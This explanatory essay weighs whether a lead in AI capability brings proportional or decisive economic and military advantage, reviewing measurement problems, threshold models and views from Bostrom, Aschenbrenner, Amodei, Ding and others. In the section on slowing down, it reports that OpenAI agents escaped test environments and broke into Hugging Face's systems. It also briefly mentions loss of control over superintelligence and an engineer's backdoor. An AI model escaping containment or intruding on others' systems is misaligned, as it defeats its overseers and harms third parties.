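# Whether a Lead in AI Brings Proportionate or Decisive Economic and Strategic Advantage

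## What the question asks

Countries and companies compete to have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead among countries, and a few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, build most of the strongest systems. Many politicians and company heads think a lead brings wealth and military power, but they disagree about how much. Some believe that slightly better AI makes a country slightly richer and stronger, while others believe that past some point a slight lead brings dominance.

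When one rival's AI is slightly better than another's, the gap between their best systems is the *capability lead*, and the extra economic output or national power it brings is the *return* to that lead. The question is how the return depends on the lead. Answering it requires some idea of how big the lead is, which is harder to determine than it sounds.

### How big a lead is depends on the unit

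The American lead over China in AI looks small in test scores but is much larger in computing power. Bloomberg Intelligence put the test-score gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state-run China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and the lead in research and development at only a few months.

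Even when a lead is measured in months, the estimate depends on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That gap is 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one number, and is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they can see, which probably explains some of the difference.

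A lead can also consist of training methods that one laboratory knows and its rivals do not. Outsiders can hardly measure such a lead, and it can disappear faster than a lead in chips. Parrack warns that China could make up much or all of the American research lead overnight by copying these methods or stealing the trained models.

"Six months behind" is itself ambiguous. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two AI powers, separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need if the leader stopped). The catch-up time is longer, because the follower advances partly by its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. In the model, borrowed ideas close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so borrowing dries up as the follower gets close, and only its slower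 research is left. If *u* is the ratio of borrowing to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

catch-up time = calendar lag × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

With *u* at 3.9, the multiplier is 2, and a six-month lag takes twelve months to close. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring them, and worked backwards from them to *u*. Together they imply that about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

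Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks a better unit cannot settle the matter for now. Nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit represents the same increase, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not that it is 10% better, just as scoring six out of ten rather than four does not make a pupil 50% better at mathematics.

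The choice of unit can even determine whether a lead appears to be growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simple case in which a task consists of many steps and a model must get every one right. For example, a model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while a model that errs on 0.5% has the same chance at about 138 steps. The gap between them is half a percentage point in accuracy, but a factor of two in task length. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, the accuracy gap shrinks to 0.005 percentage points, while the better model still handles tasks twice as long.

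Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds quite generally. On any measure with a ceiling, the gap between two developers may widen for a long time but eventually closes, even if one of them increases its computing power at a faster exponential rate forever. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap can persist or widen. The American lead over China could therefore be growing on one reasonable measure and shrinking on another, and which measure matters depends on what people want the AI for.

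### Proportional returns and thresholds

Returns are *proportional* when they grow roughly in step with the lead, so that a small lead brings a small advantage. People who expect more than proportional returns usually have very advanced AI in mind. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid progress that would follow if AI improved AI and each improvement sped up the next. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks something like this has started. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors.

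In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme return to a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority in technology and other things sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". The advantage is relative to rivals. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

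*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. It argues that advocates of racing seem to assume that AI at some level N gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N-1. If there is such a *level threshold*, returns jump for whoever reaches it, and a lead of one level is enough. But perhaps no single level has this property, and there is instead a *gap threshold*, a distance ahead of rivals beyond which the leader can dominate them. For example, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but do little against one at level 29.

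Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the gap version plausible, and it makes dominance much harder to reach. In their example, a country needs a fifteen-rung lead, so its rival has to fall far behind and not close the gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. A level threshold is easier to reach, but the leader may not have long to use its advantage. For example, a one-rung lead lasts a month if the rival climbs one rung a month.

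A lead may also matter because it can grow into a larger one. At a *feedback threshold*, the forces that widen a lead become stronger than the forces that close it, and even a small lead grows. Suppose one country is 10% ahead. If the lead grows by 5% of its own size each month, it reaches 32% after two years, and if it shrinks at that rate, it falls to 3%. The change in any one month is small in both cases. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) is named for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It reports that copying and slow investment erode early leads in some simulations, while modest leads compound into extreme dominance in others.

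### The same 10% lead under three rules

The table shows the effect of a 10% lead in capability, 110 to the rival's 100, under three made-up rules for turning capability into output. This example sets aside the problem with units for now.

| Rule | Rival's output | Leader's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: output rises in step with capability | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Steep curve: output rises with the fifth power of capability | 100 | 161 | 61% |
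| Step: output is 100 below a capability of 105 and 1,000 above it | 100 | 1,000 | tenfold |

A 10% lead brings a 61% advantage on the steep curve, even though the curve has no jump. Returns can therefore be far out of proportion to a lead without any threshold. But for a smooth curve of this kind to turn a 10% lead into the tenfold advantage in the last row, output would have to rise with about the 24th power of capability, which is unlikely in an economy.

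If both sides improve by a fifth, to 120 and 132, the straight line still gives the leader a 10% advantage and the curve still gives 61%. The step gives no advantage, because both sides have passed 105. Under the step, timing matters more than size. A lead of about 1% would have been worth as much as the 10% lead, provided that the leader was above 105 and the other side was below it.

Steep rewards can also come from how people award prizes. In Lewis's example, the best football players can earn many times more than ordinary professionals and win far more championships, even though Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than they did. This may be because football is a tournament in which winners take nearly everything. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues describe a government contract that goes entirely to the best model, even if its lead is tiny and the losing model would have done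 the job almost as well.

Whether returns look proportional again depends on the units. If a test-maker reported the fifth power of every score, the steep curve in the table would become a straight line. To say that returns are proportional is therefore incomplete without naming the measure, such as computing power or months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to split into parallel pieces. Gan's assumption that four times the computing power doubles the pace gives nearly the same figure. In contrast, nine times the chips can run roughly nine times as many AI workers.

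### Smooth progress and sudden dominance

Whether AI improves smoothly is a separate question from what a lead is worth, and even a perfect measure of progress would not answer the second. The two are often confused. There is decent evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text from a fixed sample before the later stages of training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. As Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to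 solve science problems and write code.

Gradual progress in AI can bring sudden strategic dominance. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival's AI gets steadily better at locating them. If the rival has an 80% chance of finding each submarine, and the searches are independent, it finds all ten about 11% of the time, so the defender is fairly safe. If the chance rises to 90%, the rival finds them all 35% of the time. At 99%, it finds them all 90% of the time, which leaves the defender nearly defenceless.

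A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress keeps speeding up, so the first half takes about 15 of those months. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only about halfway when the leader finished.

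Sudden progress in AI can also bring very little advantage. A computer's victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov was a surprise, but Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat world champions. The ability spread to everyone, and having the best chess program gives no country power over another.

### Getting richer and getting ahead

So far "advantage" has meant two things. An *absolute gain* makes a country better off than it was, and a *relative gain* makes it stronger compared with a rival. Suppose AI raises one country's output from 100 to 200 and its rival's from 100 to 190. Both roughly double their output, and the leader is about 5% ahead. If AI instead raises the leader's output to 130 and leaves the rival's at 100, both countries are much poorer than in the first case, but the leader is 30% ahead.

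Citizens who want higher incomes or better medicine should mostly care about the absolute gain from AI, while military planners care about the gain relative to rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that "[a]dvantage is necessarily relative" and conclude that if AI improved military power only gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They argue that a decisive military advantage would require both an extremely rapid leap and new AI that undermines nuclear deterrence.

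The distinction between a proportionate and a decisive advantage affects what it means to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, since there is no point at which one country has won and the others have lost. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be such a point. If a lead does not bring one, a country that falls behind in AI loses income and influence, which may do it serious harm, but it can still catch up.

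### What slowing down would cost

The answer helps determine how much speed is worth. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei went further and called for capabilities to improve more slowly. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used the time well.

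If returns are proportional to the lead, modest caution sacrifices little. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety laws might add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would cut a tenfold American lead in computing power to about 9.8-fold. With proportional returns, the United States would lose about 2% of its advantage. If the advantage instead depends on reaching a certain level of capability first, and that level is near and a rival is close behind, even a short delay could decide who gets there first. A government that believed this would accept a lot of risk to save a few weeks. If progress feeds on itself past a threshold, an early delay would do more damage than it first appeared to, because the lost ground would grow.

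How much a leader loses by slowing down also depends on what its rival does in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important figure is the lead the United States would have if it slowed down. Some of China's capability comes from American work, for instance through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), so a slower United States would give China less to copy. In Gan's scenario, the leader could therefore stop completely for twelve months and stay ahead. But if both countries paused for two years while their stocks of chips kept growing, and the follower then secretly restarted, it would need only 5.7 months to close the same gap.

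## The view that a lead in AI becomes decisive

Some researchers, officials and company heads think that even a short lead in AI could become decisive. Their argument has five steps:

1. At some level, AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up a great deal.
2. A lead of a few months then becomes a very large gap in capability.
3. The gap gives the leader new weapons, superior hacking and much faster industrial growth.
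4. These are enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons.
5. So whoever gets there first can dominate everyone else.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and traces it through public statements by people who hold some or all of it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for every step of the view. Most of the others argue for only some of the steps, often hedging with "could" or "may". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says that much thinking about AI policy nevertheless takes the conclusion for granted.

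### From a few months to a large gap

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Katja Grace (2014) summarises his answer in *Superintelligence 7*: it depends on how far ahead the leading project is, and faster progress makes the gap bigger. In the historical cases he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. If AI takes ten years to get from human level to superintelligence, a six-month lead is a twentieth of that time. If it takes six months, a leader with the same head start reaches superintelligence as the follower reaches human level. Bostrom added that a follower who reaches human level before the leader finishes may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress keeps accelerating.

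Aschenbrenner estimated how much automating AI research would speed it up. When he wrote, better methods were making AI training about three times as efficient each year. Soon after AI can do AI research, he expects 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. He assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times as fast. This assumption is fairly modest, since it requires each tenfold increase in effort to raise the pace by only about half.

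A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year and make training about 100,000 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take about a year.

These rates show why a short lead could matter so much. At the old pace, a laboratory six months ahead has methods about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, the same six-month lead makes its methods about 300 times as efficient.

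Aschenbrenner concedes several bottlenecks. If AI did 70% of a researcher's job instantly and people still did the other 30%, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast, so the argument depends on nearly complete automation. He expects the last parts of the job to delay this by a couple of years at most. He considers computing power a bigger obstacle, because 100 million AI researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

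Aschenbrenner says his friend James Bradbury made perhaps the most compelling version of this objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most frontier progress. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them were working on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' methods. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments, since they could check every line of code before running anything. His reply explains the academics' small contribution fairly well, but it doesn't show that better thinking can get ten times as much progress from the same chips. Aschenbrenner himself thinks it is reasonable to be uncertain about that.

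### What the leader could do with the gap

Aschenbrenner thinks falling behind in superintelligence would be harder to make up for elsewhere than falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, because superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. He imagines a century of military progress, from horses and trenches to stealth and precision weapons, happening in less than a decade. In his view, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. He writes that it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

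Aschenbrenner also expects an industrial explosion once robots can do physical work, with growth in the tens of percent a year. But this growth would take time to produce dominance. Suppose two economies start equal, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After six months the faster one is about 12% larger, and after ten years it is about ten times as large. Industrial growth therefore can't make a lead of a few months decisive unless the follower keeps growing slowly for years. His case that a lead of months can be decisive rests instead on hacking that shuts down a rival's military, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and engineered diseases, all of which need much less manufacturing.

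Nuclear weapons could keep a lead from becoming decisive, because even a much weaker country can use them to deter an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, and drones the size of mice might sabotage them. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile the rival still managed to launch.

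*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats this step more cautiously. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. A state with *subnuclear dominance* can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. A state with a *strategic monopoly* also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals "subject to its will".

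Only a strategic monopoly would fit Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. A country with subnuclear dominance might win any conventional war, but it would still have reason not to threaten the survival of a nuclear power. So the first three steps of the argument could be true, and AI could change the balance of power enormously, without enabling anyone to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, but they expect rivals to anticipate this advantage and sabotage the leader's AI projects first. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

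### What AI companies have said

AI companies have also made parts of this argument. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for tighter limits on chip exports. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get those chips, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", with two countries making extremely rapid progress in science and technology. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while.

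Amodei was unsure whether a unipolar world would last, but he thought that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He didn't expect equality to be stable either. With equally good AI, China might still pull ahead militarily, since it could put more talent and money into military uses and has a large industrial base. This counts against the view that the best model decides everything, because China's advantage would come from how it used its AI.

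Amodei's language had grown stronger by January 2026. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports that he compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model. If so, a company with a modest lead in capability can win nearly all its contests with certain rivals, though customers may also have avoided Chinese models over security concerns. Rivals could still catch up with a company that wins these contracts.

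Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on and Amadori and colleagues quote. The prediction is about the years that follow, so it could still come true. So far, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones on average. A company raising money also has a reason to tell investors that the winners will keep their lead.

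OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", which sounds like support for a decisive lead. He also thinks that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence, here called one point.

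If each point of intelligence multiplied the value of AI by ten, value would rise in proportion to spending. Super-exponential value means that the multiplier keeps rising, for instance from 10 to 20 to 40. Value would then grow faster than cost, which is why Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. A constant lead in intelligence would also bring a growing advantage. On these made-up numbers, a rival who always stayed one point behind would have a tenth of the leader's value at first, then a twentieth, then a fortieth.

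But that holds only if the leader keeps the value for itself. Altman suggests it may not, because AI may turn out like the transistor, whose benefits spread through almost the whole economy. He also observes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a follower can soon buy what the leader had at a fraction of the price. As evidence, he notes that the price per token (a small chunk of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gives no figures for the claim about value. That claim is a reason to invest in AI, but it is little help in judging what a lead over a rival is worth.

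### What the White House has said

The American government has endorsed this conclusion more clearly than the reasoning behind it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The three officials who signed its introduction expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global AI standards and gain large economic and military benefits. One of them, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States must win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power", as Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reported.

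In these statements, the officials call for winning the race in AI but do not explain how a lead would become permanent. They compare it to the space race. The United States won the race to the Moon in 1969, but the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for another two decades.

Some of the White House's policies also fit poorly with the idea that a small lead in capability is decisive. The plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that they become global standards, even though this gives every rival the same models. It also describes slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a lack of good models, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. These policies suit a government that wants the world to build on American technology and American firms to use it well. They would make little sense if the government expected the first country to reach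 some level of AI to dominate the rest.

### Where the holders disagree

The people who think a lead could be decisive disagree about who would have the advantage and what it would consist of.

| Holder | Who leads | What the lead consists of | What it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One project, possibly a small one | A large enough gap over other projects | World domination |
| Aschenbrenner | A country and its allies | One to three years on superintelligence, or months if progress is very fast | Military dominance, even over nuclear powers |
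| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state | Sole possession of superintelligence | Subnuclear dominance or a strategic monopoly |
| Amodei | The United States and its allies | Millions of chips that China lacks | A lead that might last |
| Anthropic's pitch deck | A company | The best models of 2025 and 2026 | A lead that other companies cannot close |
| White House | A country | The largest AI ecosystem | Control of standards, and broad economic and military benefits |

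In Bostrom's version, a lead becomes decisive once the gap is large enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closer to a level threshold, in which the decisive advantage comes from having superintelligence when nobody else does. Aschenbrenner uses both. He writes that those who have superintelligence will have complete dominance over those who do not, which is a level threshold, but he also measures the necessary lead in months or years. If progress is fast enough, a rival a few months behind is still well below the level when the leader reaches it, so both thresholds are met. If progress is slow, that rival is only just below the level, so the leader can meet the level threshold without a large gap in capability.

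The argument that a lead becomes decisive is weaker for economic power than for military power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on, since AI agents could do the work of skilled workers. This seems much closer to proportional returns, because the number of AI workers rises roughly in step with the number of chips. They describe a threshold at which a lead becomes decisive only when they discuss weapons that could overturn deterrence.

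A jump in productivity too small to let a company dominate could also be enough for a large country. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a project costing tens of billions would need to become hundreds of times as productive. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple it to match everyone else combined.

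The dominance argument also assumes that the leader keeps its best AI to itself, or at least away from its rivals. A company that did this would have to turn down a lot of money. Grace points out that AI could become far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if its maker sold copies to customers with different aims.

Even if a country gains a decisive advantage, control of it may fall to a few people rather than the government. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow the political and military authorities above them, perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer put into the system.

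### The step that carries most weight

The argument depends most on a lead of months growing into a very large gap. Otherwise, the follower reaches the same level soon after the leader, leaving the leader only a few months to invent, build and use weapons that can disarm a nuclear power. A larger gap gives the leader more time, so a failed weapon or a slow factory matters less.

This step holds only if progress speeds up greatly and the speedup lasts long enough for the gap to open before diminishing returns set in. The follower must also be unable to copy what the leader learns. Faster progress makes copying more valuable, because a thief who steals six months of work gains a factor of 300 instead of 1.8.

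Aschenbrenner himself gives strong reasons to doubt that a lead in ideas is safe. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key methods, many of which someone could explain in a one-hour call. If China stole the automated researcher itself, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might overtake the United States by being less careful. He sensibly concludes that the laboratories must lock down their secrets, but this means the lead he describes is decisive only if they succeed.

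Amodei's version is stronger on this point because it depends on chips, which can't be copied over the internet, and he doubts that anyone could smuggle a million of them. But it requires export controls to work for years, and China to stay unable to make enough good chips of its own.

The other steps have demanding conditions too. New weapons will follow quickly only if the main obstacle is research, rather than testing, manufacturing or training soldiers to use them. Disarming a nuclear power requires finding and destroying nearly all of its weapons at the first attempt, as in the example of the ten submarines. The leader must also be confident of success beforehand, which is hard with weapons that nobody has used in a war.

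The argument requires every step to hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each of the first four steps an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together about 41%. But the steps are not independent. AI that sped up research enough to open a huge gap would probably also be good at designing weapons and finding submarines, so that person's figure should be higher. Even a much lower figure would be enough to worry a government, given the stakes.

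The first four steps also do not guarantee the last. The leader has to be willing to use its advantage, and Bostrom thought a group of humans would be less likely to do so than a superintelligence acting for itself. The leader also has to keep control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues consider whether it can do so the main disagreement between people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction. Both groups largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but those who expect extinction think humans will lose control of it, in which case the country that built it first would gain nothing.

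## The view that a lead in AI pays in proportion

Other researchers expect a small lead in AI to bring only a small and temporary advantage. They regard AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity. It is useful almost everywhere, but firms and armies benefit only after they have trained staff, reorganised their work and bought new equipment. That takes years, even in the country that invents the best model. Its rivals copy the model in the meantime, so they have something nearly as good by the time the leader has learned to use its AI well.

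Suppose one country's AI makes people 50% more productive at the tasks they use it for, and its rival's AI makes them 45% more productive. If both countries use AI for a fifth of their work, output rises by 10% in the first and 9% in the second. The lead adds one percentage point, and a lead twice as large would add two. But if the rival uses its weaker AI for two fifths of its work, its output rises by 18%, which is more than the 10% gained by the country with the better AI.

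### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He asks why some countries were better than others at putting new technologies to use on a large scale, whereas many scholars attribute the rise of powerful countries to their *leading sectors*, the new industries where those countries were first to invent and took most of the profits.

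| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries | Higher productivity across the economy |
| When it comes | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| What puts a country ahead | Inventing first and dominating the new industry | Spreading the technology more widely than rivals do |
| What a country needs most | Top laboratories and companies | Broad engineering education, and close links between universities and industry |

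Leading-sector theory implies that America's main asset in AI is companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas in Ding's view it is the much larger number of ordinary engineers who can fit a model to a hospital's records or a factory's machines. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI, and that governments should train large pools of engineers.

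The theory applies only to technologies that are general enough. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives three tests: the technology keeps improving, it has many different uses in many industries, and its benefits depend on changes in related technologies. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so screws fail the second test. AI passes all three fairly clearly.

The third test explains the delay. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor. The test also explains why countries benefit unequally. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities adjusted better to the demand for computing skills. A country that stole a trained model would still have to develop a workforce that knows how to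 use it.

### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions take it up, as with earlier technologies. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

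Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use them as separate stages. In slides that the World Bank published, Narayanan gives an example from programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

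One reason for the gap between models and products is that tests measure the wrong thing. AI can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Another is reliability. If a lawyer has to check every citation, a model that gets 98% of them right saves little more time than one that gets 95% right. But a slight improvement can save hours of work if it makes the model reliable enough for the lawyer to stop checking.

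In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Humans have gained that ability through their tools more than through raw intelligence. A very capable AI without laboratories, factories or permission to act would have little power. Similarly, a country with many more robots and better-trained soldiers could be more powerful than a rival with slightly better AI.

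The essay dates from April 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a period of faster progress. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still think that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

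This combination is coherent, but it gives less support to the claim that leads are worth little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the core of their thesis is how technology affects society, rather than any specific impact. Someone could accept their account, expect a given country to adopt AI within five years, and conclude that a one-year lead would matter a lot.

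### Why armed forces may also be slow

Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to military power. They expect AI to strengthen armed forces through many improvements at once, in communications, intelligence and logistics as well as weapons. It would also make industry more productive, helping a country produce more and better equipment. They expect the largest effects to come late. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, those effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

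A military can't do this alone, because most of the engineers and most of the uses are in the civilian economy. Ding and Dafoe therefore predict that a broad AI industry will help a military more than a few star researchers or the most advanced models will. Their evidence comes from electricity. Before and during the First World War, Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in radio, which required a broad electrical industry. They acknowledge that one case can't establish a general rule.

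There is some evidence of delay with AI too. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for secret work, and puts the American lead over China at two to three months. If an army is three months ahead but takes a year to approve a model, a rival that takes six months will have equally good AI in service three months earlier.

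Graylin also cites reports that American forces planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 20 months old. This supports the point about certification, since the delay was several times longer than the lead. But it counts against the forecast of the 2050s, because the military found a use for a commercial model in under two years, without waiting for decades of industrial change. The forecast could still be right about the largest effects.

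Some weapons may need few complementary changes. Ding and Dafoe accept that specialised military AI with little connection to the civilian economy will emerge. Hacking is the most obvious case, because a country can attack a rival's computers without retraining its workforce or rebuilding its factories. Graylin replies that such advantages disappear quickly. Soon after Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its hacking ability, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on new cybersecurity tests. Both companies are American, however, so this doesn't show how fast China can match the United States.

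### Rivals copy the frontier

Slow adoption alone would not make a lead worthless. A country with the best AI could spend ten years learning to use it and still end up ahead if nobody else had anything similar. The argument also depends on rivals catching up during those years.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that countries should not give up safety rules to win the AI race. One reason is that a temporary burst of speed doesn't produce a lasting lead, because AI is software and spreads very quickly. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears within months, it isn't worth permanently weakening safety rules to get it.

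The figures show that China was catching up on the measure used, but Lewis's point about test scores implies that they don't show how much the remaining difference matters. They also don't show that China could keep catching up if American laboratories stopped releasing their best models.

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) also doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate. China has made itself a "fast follower" that stays close behind at much lower cost. Drexel accepts that a self-improving superintelligence could produce a lead that rivals can't close, but thinks this unlikely, partly because many optimistic researchers had become more sceptical of it. Drexel wrote this in June 2026, before Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development, which weakens this part of the argument.

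Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is partly a prediction about what companies and governments will choose to do.

### Several races at once

If a country's advantage depends on using AI as well as building it, the country with the best models may still be behind overall. Colin Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish five races between the United States and China. In four, the countries compete to develop the best AI, to bring it into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it throughout their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with AI technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should avoid.

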